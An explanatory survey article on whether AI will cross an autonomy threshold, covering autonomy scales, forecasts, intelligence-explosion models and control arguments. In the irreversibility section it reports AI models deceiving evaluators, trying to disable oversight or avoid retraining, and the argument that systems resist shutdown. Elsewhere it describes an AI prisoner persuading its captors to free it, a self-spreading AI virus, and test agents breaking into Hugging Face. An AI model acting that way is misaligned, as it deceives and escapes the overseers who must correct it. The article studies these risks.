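# Whether AI Crosses an Autonomy Threshold, and When: The Positions and the Evidence

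## What an autonomy threshold in AI would be

An autonomy threshold is a proposed point past which artificial intelligence (AI) no longer depends on people in some way. Writers on the subject have at least five kinds of independence in mind, ranging from finishing a long task unsupervised to surviving in a world without humans. The idea has drawn more attention with the spread of AI agents, which are AI models that developers equip to take actions over many steps, such as browsing the web or running code. Some researchers think AI will reach a point after which it acts for itself and the situation changes in kind, while others think autonomy grows by degrees and no such point exists. Experts' estimates of when AI will cross a threshold range from under two years to more than eighty, and some say it never will.

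Such a point is often called a Rubicon, because "crossing the Rubicon" means taking a step that cannot be reversed. The Rubicon was the river at the edge of Italy proper. Roman law did not allow Julius Caesar, a provincial governor, to command an army inside Italy, but he led a legion across the river in January 49 BC. This was an act of rebellion that he could not undo, and the civil war that followed ended with him as dictator.

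Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applied the image to AI in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He argued that AI systems may soon build their own successors with no human involved, and wrote that if this happens "we will cross a Rubicon into a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". His worry in that sentence is that nobody can predict what follows, whereas the Roman story emphasizes that Caesar could not go back.

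Other writers use the similar image of a point of no return. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a news report from November 2026, describes a warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as one about a technological point of no return, though Wang's own word was "handover", meaning that society passes control to AI. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) is about the broader social damage that follows from using AI without restraint, whether or not AI acts for itself.

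### Autonomy, agency, intelligence and consciousness

Autonomy is how far an AI system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions, and in a stronger sense it includes forming goals that nobody assigned. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on either term. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree with several dimensions. A system's autonomy depends, in this account, on how far it directs itself, how much it can do without help, and where people deploy it.

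An AI agent can have high autonomy and little agency, or the reverse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It has little agency because it can do almost nothing, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day, working through calculations with no one watching. An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

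Intelligence is also distinct from agency. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins, is highly capable but does not usually count as an agent, because it only makes predictions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) contrasts such systems with a robot vacuum cleaner, a very limited agent that learns the map of a room, checks the dust level and switches itself on. The paper describes agency as a profile of seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing among them, planning, learning from surprises, and autonomy, which is the exercise of the other six without outside control. Each comes in degrees, so a system can score high on planning and low on autonomy.

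Philosophers dispute whether agency requires consciousness. On a standard definition, an agent is something that can act intentionally, and *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) notes that whether this requires consciousness depends on deeper assumptions about the mind. Much of the AI literature avoids this question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) does not require human-like mental states, since a robot can cross a room and do complex work there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) likewise gives an account of autonomy that does not require an agent to be alive or conscious. An AI system could therefore pass any of the thresholds below whether or not it has experiences.

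*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that some philosophers object to engineers calling machines "autonomous" when they are merely automatic. The Greek root of "autonomy" is *nomos*, law, and many traditions reserve the term for persons who determine their own actions and are responsible for them, whereas an automaton only moves by itself. This is a reasonable objection to loose talk of machines "deciding", but it provides no clear test for telling the autonomous from the automatic, and the same paper ends up treating the boundary between them as fluid.

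### Five candidates for the threshold

The least demanding candidate for an autonomy threshold is finishing long tasks unsupervised. One such task is reproducing a published study, where the agent gets the study's code, installs the software it needs, runs everything and answers questions about the output. On CORE-Bench, a test made up of such tasks, the best system in September 2024 scored about 21.5% on the hardest set. By December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95.5%, and one of the test's creators declared the test solved, as Clark recounts. AI has plainly crossed this threshold for some kinds of work. The problem with using it as a threshold is that there is always a longer task.

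A second candidate for the threshold is an AI system forming its own end goals. A passenger gives a driverless taxi its end goal, the destination, and the car works out sub-goals such as the route, lane changes and braking. The car would cross this threshold if it set off for a destination that no one had given it. In a July 2026 update of their paper, Chai and Railton still found that people mostly set the end goals of AI systems, but the two saw nothing in the idea of agency that requires this. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) uses a three-level scale, with the top level for AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight.

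*The Start Button Problem* (2025) imagines a plant that builds cars with no human involvement, except that an operator must press a button at the start of each production cycle. The thought experiment is meant to separate autonomous action from a fixed sequence of computation that somebody else began, but the button establishes only who started the run. The same paper discusses a test in which GPT-4, after an initial human prompt, made up a lie that went beyond its explicit instructions. The model chose this means itself, but neither that choice nor the human prompt is enough to establish whether it had a goal of its own.

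The third candidate is an AI system copying and sustaining itself against its operators' wishes. Clark, in *Self-sustaining AI viruses; pacing AI progress; confusion about AI and creativity*, reports that researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions have built a prototype virus that uses openly available AI models to spread between computers and runs on the processors of the machines it has infected. So copying and self-support are possible, but this virus did what its makers built it to do. To cross the threshold fully, a system would have to behave this way after its operators had tried to stop it.

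The fourth candidate, and the one Clark has in mind, is automating AI research, so that a leading model trains its own successor without help. People often call the resulting loop recursive self-improvement, because each better AI is then better at the research that produces the next. According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to improving models, and others only for AI that does the whole job. AI met the loose definition years ago, when engineers began using one generation of models to write code for the next, but it has not met the strict one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues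 (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found in October that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, reached a similar verdict by experiment. Their test gives agents 45 AI development tasks, each with a working baseline and a best possible score, and measures how much of the gap between the two an agent closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent solves 74%, the agent has closed 71% of the gap. The strongest of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%. The top of the scale is a perfect score, such as 100% accuracy, so this result does not mean the model can do 30% of a researcher's job.

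The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, offers a sharper test of automation, which is to ask what would happen to output if you took the people away. Cotra names three points along the way to automation.

- Adequacy comes when removing the humans first costs less than 100% of output, so that the machines can make some progress alone, however slow.
- Parity comes when removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing the humans.
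- Supremacy comes when removing the humans would raise output. Chess is already there, since a human partner adds nothing to a chess computer.

Cotra defines full automation as a point a little beyond parity, where the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%. Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached even adequacy, and that agents left alone would get stuck within weeks, but was not certain.

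The last candidate threshold is an AI system's ability to survive without any humans. No sector of the economy has ever run without them. If all farm workers vanished, the tractors would stand idle and output would fall to zero, however much the tractors contribute today. An AI system that survived alone would have to maintain the whole supply chain behind its computers. If a power station failed, for example, machines would have to repair it with parts made by other machines. Cotra calls such a system self-sufficient AI.

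A system could meet some of these five without meeting others. A virus can copy itself without being able to do AI research, and a data centre full of automated researchers would stop working if human workers stopped supplying it with electricity.

### Three senses of a qualitative break

People who expect a threshold usually expect a change in kind, and that phrase also covers several claims. The change may be in what a system can do. It may be in how AI progresses, if improvements begin to speed up further improvement. Or it may be in whether people can still change course. A system can pass one of these thresholds without passing the others.

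Cotra's adequacy point marks a change only in what AI is able to do. Suppose that tens of thousands of agents, left to themselves, would advance AI research slightly over several years, where earlier agents would have stalled. That would be a new ability, but progress would not speed up, because human researchers would still be far faster, and people could end the experiment whenever they liked. Cotra thinks nobody would know when the point was reached, because no company would hand over its research to systems that could barely do it.

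AI progress could speed up without any one system doing something new. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical ideas but thinks it may not need to, because most advances come from scaling up a working system, finding what breaks and fixing it. Very large numbers of agents doing this work could make each generation of AI take less time to develop than the last. Each agent would have only ordinary skills, and the company running them or a government could still turn them off.

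Reversibility can be lost even if ability and pace stay the same. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, asks what happens if people off-load their decisions to machines. Hospitals, firms and ministries might do so one decision at a time, each for a good reason, until nobody is left who can take the work back. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group proposes related limits called "Silicon Boundaries", levels of AI use beyond which the harm to social stability outweighs the benefit and may become irreversible. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon was a threshold only in this sense, because he could not undo it but his legion was no stronger afterwards.

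Clark's warning about a Rubicon mainly concerns the dynamics of progress, while Wang's warning about a "handover" concerns reversibility, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Two graded scales

Several researchers have tried to grade autonomy. Feng and colleagues define five levels by how much is left for the user to do. They illustrate every level with the same request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model, its tools and its environment the same throughout.

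| Level | User's role | How the work on the report goes | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans, searches and analyses; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request | Everything; the agent acts only when called |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it; the agent reads the literature while the user analyses data | Take over the agent's work at any time |
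| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which literature to explore further | Comment, pause and request changes |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off on the report's format | Approve, reject or supply what is missing |
| L5 | Observer | The agent turns the original request into a finished report | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

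The model is the same in every row, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can operate at L1. They would measure an agent's level by having it try a set of tasks alone, then adding a little more human help each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The level depends on the least help the agent needs to reach that rate.

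They also show that a step on the scale may mean little. An L5 agent might earn money on its own, while an L4 agent fails to but would succeed if a user clicked "approve". A company whose rule counts only unaided success would rate the first agent as more dangerous, though the risks are much the same.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel start from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Their scale rates how independent an AI system is from its "principal", the person or group it acts for.

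| Level | What the system does | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Acts only as the principal dictates | |
| A.1, restricted | Performs a single automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | |
| A.2, partial | Performs a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take control | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| A.3, intermediate | Performs most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions | AlphaGo; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
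| A.4, high | Performs all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the others | Waymo's driverless car |
| A.5, full | Performs all tasks without oversight or control | |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, the same autonomy level as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which can operate a web browser. AlphaGo scores lower than Claude on the other three properties they grade, which are efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. The highest level of goal complexity is the same as the second candidate threshold, a system that can generate its own goals without limit, and none of the four systems reaches it.

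"Fully autonomous" may describe a system that people can stop or one that they cannot, because the two scales differ at their highest levels. At Feng and colleagues' L5 the user keeps an off-switch, whereas at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.5 the principal has lost control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think nobody should aim for A.5 unless the system is contained, robustly aligned with human aims and limited in what it can do.

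### Time horizon and median forecast

Arguments about when a threshold will arrive rely on two measures. The first is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR publishes. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a programmer four hours, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones, its 50% time horizon is four hours. Its 80% horizon would be shorter, perhaps one hour. Both figures refer to the programmer's time, and the model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

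Clark gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and reads the measure as showing how long AI can work independently. Strictly, the horizon measures ability. How independently a model works in use also depends on where its developers have placed it on a scale like Feng and colleagues', and the horizon does not measure that placement.

The second measure is the median forecast, the date by which a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of having happened. Clark puts the chance of automated AI research at about 30% by the end of 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. If the chance rises evenly through 2028, the median falls around the end of August. That is not a prediction that it will happen in that month. Clark leaves about a 40% chance that it happens after 2028 or never, and says that such a miss would reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach.

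*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, gives a pooled 50% date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is 19 years after Clark's date, but the milestones differ, so the gap reflects more than disagreement about speed. Cotra warns that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median time remaining. A forecaster who in late 2026 gives 2029 for one version of the threshold might give 2032 or 2035 for another without changing any belief about how fast AI is improving.

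## The case that crossing it is a qualitative break

The idea of a critical point is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing compared minds with an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. He was answering Ada Lovelace, who had written a century earlier that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. If Lovelace was right, a machine responds to an idea put into it and then falls quiet, like a small pile in which a neutron from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the same neutron sets off a disturbance that grows until it destroys the pile.

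Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", since an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical, and that a single idea may lead them to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but admitted he had no convincing argument that it could.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave an argument that crossing the threshold would be a qualitative break. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wanted this to happen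 and believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

The first step of the argument is hard to fault. If people can build the machine, and it is better than people at building machines, it can presumably improve on their work. But the argument does not establish how large the later improvements would be. Each new machine might be only slightly better than the last, with the gains shrinking towards nothing, so an explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too fast. Good (1962) had already addressed a different worry, that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, by proposing to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

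In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) added that the arrival of superhuman intelligence would be a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded" and can no longer be used for prediction. Clark's Rubicon is a version of this claim. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations at much higher speed to open a comparable gap between themselves and us. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

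Vinge can consistently hold that nobody can forecast what lies past the singularity and still predict a disaster there, because it is possible to predict an outcome without predicting the steps. A weak chess player facing a strong computer cannot guess its moves but can be sure of losing. A more serious objection than inconsistency concerns the premise that Vinge shares with Good. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the philosopher David Thorstad among several critics who think that arguments for a singularity assume rapidly accelerating growth without enough support.

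### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

Suppose each improvement to an AI system leads, on average, to k further improvements of the same size. Those lead to k² more, and so on. Counting the first improvement, the total is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1−k) when k is below 1. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. When k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

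There is a sharp line at k = 1, but the effects rise steeply before it. Raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the total by ten, even though k stays below 1. When k is close to 1, it is also hard to tell which side of the line it is on. After 20 rounds of follow-up improvements, the running total is about 19 at k = 0.99 and about 23 at k = 1.01, a difference too small to detect in noisy data. After 500 rounds, the totals are 99 and roughly 14,500.

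Crossing the line does not guarantee a fast explosion, because the speed also depends on how long each round takes, which the model leaves out. At k = 1.01, each round yields 1% more than the one before. If a round lasts a year, the yearly yield takes about 70 years to double. People would notice a break only if k were well above 1 or rounds were very short.

### Returns to research

In a 2025 paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked a more realistic version of the question, which is whether fully automated AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion, one that comes from better algorithms, data and code running on much the same chips. Software matters because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while a chip factory takes years to build.

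Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a recent version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Clark, Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They describe an intelligence explosion as years of progress squeezed into months or less, and call it a "qualitative shift" from the fast but mostly steady progress of recent years.

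Part of their case is the size of the workforce AI could supply. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that fill a human researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power could do the work of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

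Whether such a workforce would keep speeding up depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. That is more than the doubling that produced the gain, so the next round goes faster. If r is 0.7, the software becomes only about 1.6 times as efficient, and progress slows.

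If A is the quality of the software and AI does all the research, then dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates when r, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1. Below 1, the software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the most cited estimates of r. It uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compares it with measured efficiency gains in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields extend well below 1, in one case to 0.38.

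Chan and colleagues calculate what the central estimates imply. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, and the progress that would take a year at today's pace takes five weeks.

That result is sensitive to r. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r at about 1.4 only stretches the 17 months to about two years. But with β at 1 and r at 1.05, reaching the tenfold speed-up would take about ten years and 66 doublings, which would make the software some 10²⁰ times better. The software would very probably reach physical limits first, so an r slightly above 1 is not enough, as with k.

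The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do a tenth of the work, and each step has to wait for the one before, research can go at most ten times faster, even if AI's share takes no time. If they do a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. The limit is again 1/(1−k), where k is now the automated share, which is why the last few tasks matter so much to people who expect a break. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has good data on which tasks people will still have to do.

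### Limits from computing power and time

The main objection to the case from r is that researchers need expensive chips to test their ideas, and a software explosion multiplies the researchers while the number of chips stays roughly the same. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies. In a standard economic model with that share, having eight times as many researchers and no more chips only doubles the effective research effort. Allowing for this divides r by three, which lowers their central estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low for an explosion.

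In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers can replace chips, and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, researchers and chips are strong substitutes, so a company short of chips could make up for it with cleverer researchers. The second accounts for the fact that frontier experiments grow as AI models do. In that model, researchers and chips are strong complements, and extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips.

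Defenders of the explosion reply that researchers can often learn from small experiments how a method will behave at a larger scale, and that millions of AI researchers might do this better. That may be right, but no one has shown it at the scales in question. More efficient algorithms do not remove the problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power each experiment needs but also increase the size of the frontier models that the experiments have to match. Ho and Whitfill propose to settle the question by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers.

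In a note on the economics of the question, METR (2026) reviewed the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, chips and experiments. It did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but it is weaker than Good's claim that the explosion was beyond question.

Growth is also limited by what Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. Some models of an explosion predict infinite capability by a certain date, which everyone takes as a sign that the model fails before then. Ord shows that growth cannot head towards such a date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a leading AI system can take three months or more. If that stays fixed, there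 are at most four generations a year, however much each one improves on the last.

The same analysis gives some support to people who expect a break. Their case does not depend on a literal singularity, because growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity on any date. But Ord also points out that these models mostly describe AI becoming cheaper to run, and so more numerous, which is a labour explosion. A very large number of mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one exceptional researcher would. So even if r is above 1, that alone does not show that AI will be able to do something new in kind.

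### Autonomy, generality and intelligence combined

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) bases the break on what a system can do, and his argument does not depend on a feedback loop. He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of three properties: autonomy, generality (working across many subjects and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks).

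Each property is fairly manageable without the others. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting protein structures but can do little else. A driverless taxi acts without supervision, but only on roads. A chatbot that only answers questions can discuss almost anything, but a person has to decide what to do with the answers. Aguirre thinks humans are so effective because they have all three properties together. A system that had all three at the level of the best humans could replace people entirely, since no part of a job would still need a person. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which may be very strong in one or two of the properties but never in all three.

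This argument assumes that the danger comes mainly from the combination of properties, and that developers can hold one property back while they advance the others. The first assumption is plausible for loss of control, though a narrow tool for designing viruses could do enormous harm without any autonomy. The second is harder to defend if autonomy is a design decision, as Feng and colleagues hold, because a company with a general and intelligent tool could then turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software and removing the requests for approval.

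A further objection is that all three properties come in degrees. Today's AI agents have a good deal of each, and no one can say exactly when they acquired the combination. Aguirre can answer that the claim concerns systems that match or exceed top human ability in all three at once. Even if progress towards that demanding standard is gradual, reaching it could bring a large change. As long as an agent fails at some essential part of a job, the employer has to keep a person, who can notice when something goes wrong. Once the agent can do every essential part, the employer no longer has that reason to keep anyone.

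### The end of trial and error

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing it. Early aircraft crashed, investigators worked out why, and designers changed the next model. The irreversibility argument is that this method stops working once an AI system can prevent people from correcting it. People might still learn from a failure what they did wrong, but they could no longer use the lesson, so safety would depend on getting the last correctable system right.

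The argument has three premises. One is that a capable system would have some reason to resist correction. Aguirre's chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* gives the usual explanation, that almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off. A system told to make a lot of money could work this out without fearing death. The chapter also reports that AI models in tests have already deceived their evaluators and tried to disable oversight or avoid retraining.

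Another premise is that the system could succeed. Vinge defended it with a thought experiment about a prisoner held in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner can talk to them only over a limited connection, but has a year to think for about every half minute of their time. Sooner or later, the prisoner's "helpful advice" would lead them to open the door. The argument depends on the captors acting on the advice and having no fast, trustworthy AI of their own to check it. It shows that confinement could fail, but Vinge drew a stronger conclusion.

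The last premise is that people would not find the problem in time. A strong objection is that resistance also comes in degrees. A weak system will try to avoid correction and fail, its developers will see the attempt, and trial and error will keep working as long as the attempts fail. Every clumsy attempt that developers catch is useful evidence. One reply is that a system that understands its situation may behave well until resistance would succeed, so good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence about a strong one. Another is that the lessons from failed attempts carry over only if the next system resembles the last. Ord warns that self-improving AI would produce larger jumps between models, which would take away society's chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful ones.

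The irreversibility argument does not require an intelligence explosion, but one would make it much stronger. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold that combines the two ideas. AI agents cross it if they can improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. An agent past this threshold that copied itself onto the internet might look harmless at first and become extremely dangerous months or years later. Clymer and colleagues say that AI may never cross this threshold.

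People could also lose the ability to correct AI by gradually handing decisions over to it, as Boudreaux described, even if no system resists them. Aguirre adds that competition would push them to do this, because a chief executive whose rivals decide faster with AI has to adopt it too, and is eventually left to click "yes". This argument assumes only competition and useful machines, so its premises are easier to accept. But it gives less support to the idea of a threshold, because people lose control over years and no single decision marks the crossing.

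### Intelligence without agency

If the danger comes from systems that pursue goals, developers might avoid it by building systems that have none. Bengio and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name "Scientist AI". Their system would be designed to understand the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and express its uncertainty as probabilities.

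Turing's pile and Good's explosion suggest that a sufficiently intelligent system will cross the threshold whatever its makers intend. Bengio thinks the threshold concerns agency, so a system could become far more intelligent than any person without crossing it. That would also weaken Vinge's prison story, in which the prisoner's advice is dangerous because the prisoner wants to get out. A system with no goals would have nothing to gain from a misleading answer.

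The argument depends on two premises. The first is that training can produce a very intelligent system with no hidden goals, which no one has yet demonstrated at the frontier. The second is that the system would stay that way in use. This is more doubtful, because anyone could ask such a system which action would best achieve some aim, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could do the asking, and the system and the program together would be an agent.

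Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build agents, and the existence of a safe alternative does not stop them. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose using their non-agentic system, the Scientist AI, as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough. People could still use agents under this proposal, but whoever runs them would have to install the guardrail, and the guardrail would have to predict the consequences of an action at least as well as the agent proposing it.

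## The case that there is no line to cross

Some researchers who doubt that AI will visibly cross a line find this reassuring, because gradual change leaves people time to adapt and lets them decide how much power an AI system gets. Others find it alarming, because people who lose control in small steps may never see a moment to object.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the reassuring view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count even electricity as a normal technology, and they think AI may matter as much. They object to treating AI as a separate species that will shape its own future.

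Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it. People and firms then decide whether to use the products, and eventually whole industries reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model speeds up only the early ones. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), points to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They therefore expect the large effects of AI to take decades, even if models improve quickly.

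The atomic bomb is the usual example of a technological milestone. Everyone could see that it worked, and it changed the war and world politics almost at once. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the arrival of artificial general intelligence will be neither as obvious nor as immediate in its effects. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some commentators called it AGI and others saw a marginal improvement at best. In February 2026, Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* disputed a commentary in *Nature* that declared AGI had arrived. Because experts disagree about whether AGI is already here, it is not a useful marker. This is an objection to using AGI as the name of a threshold, but it is weaker against thresholds with a practical test, such as Cotra's test of what would happen to output if the people left.

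The prediction about immediate effects depends on what society permits. Whether an AI system can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether anyone lets it run large experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody should or will, so the system could not fill the job however capable it was. They conclude that whether AI outperforms people at most jobs depends partly on conditions outside the model, so no laboratory test of the model can establish it.

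In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, replied that something on the scale of electricity seems fairly abnormal. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that effects may be gradual at first, but this does not show that AI belongs with earlier technologies. The objection is logically correct. Slow adoption so far is evidence about the next few years, but it becomes weaker the more future systems differ from present ones.

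In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and Cotra discussed a possible disagreement. Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations, and that this limits the speed of progress. Cotra asked what would happen if skills learned where data is plentiful carried over to areas where it is scarce. If they carry over well, an AI system could be competent from the start at a new employer, and much of this limit would disappear.

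Self-improvement is a harder case for the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly answer that many limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Even if a model finds a promising drug in an hour, the drug still has to go through a clinical trial. But adoption can be very fast inside an AI company, where the people who build the model are also its first users. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin in a few companies while hospitals and ministries were still learning to use earlier products. Slow adoption would delay the effects on everyone else, but it would not prevent the explosion.

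In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they could be wrong about self-improvement and that it might bring some sudden effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced an organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, leading AI agents wrote AI research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. The three see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended ones. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as early evidence from two case studies, and a better model could overturn it.

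### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against a point of no return by distinguishing capability from power. Capability is what a system can do on a set task, while power is how far it can change its surroundings, which depends on the access people give it. They think definitions of advanced AI often mix the two. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, includes both proving unsolved theorems and ordering materials in his description of "powerful AI". Proving theorems is a capability, but ordering materials requires somebody to supply an account and a budget. People can withhold these at any level of capability, so in this view no level makes human control infeasible.

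This argument works only if a system cannot get access that people have withheld. A model that is very good at breaking into computers may be able to take permissions nobody gave it. In that case capability gives the system power, and the question becomes how capable it has to be to do this reliably.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, arguing that known control methods would have prevented the break-in. This fits their view that what an agent can do depends on the surroundings people build for it. But they were less confident than in 2025, when they had written that controlling AI without aligning it with human aims did not even seem particularly hard. They now called control an unsolved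 problem and said that people would be able to control more capable agents only if they invested enough in control methods.

That is a significant retreat from their original argument, in which people could keep control at every level of capability. In the newer one, control methods have to keep pace with capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously optimistic that the methods can. If the methods fell behind, control would fail at some level of capability, and it would be reasonable to call that level a threshold.

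### Autonomy as a design choice

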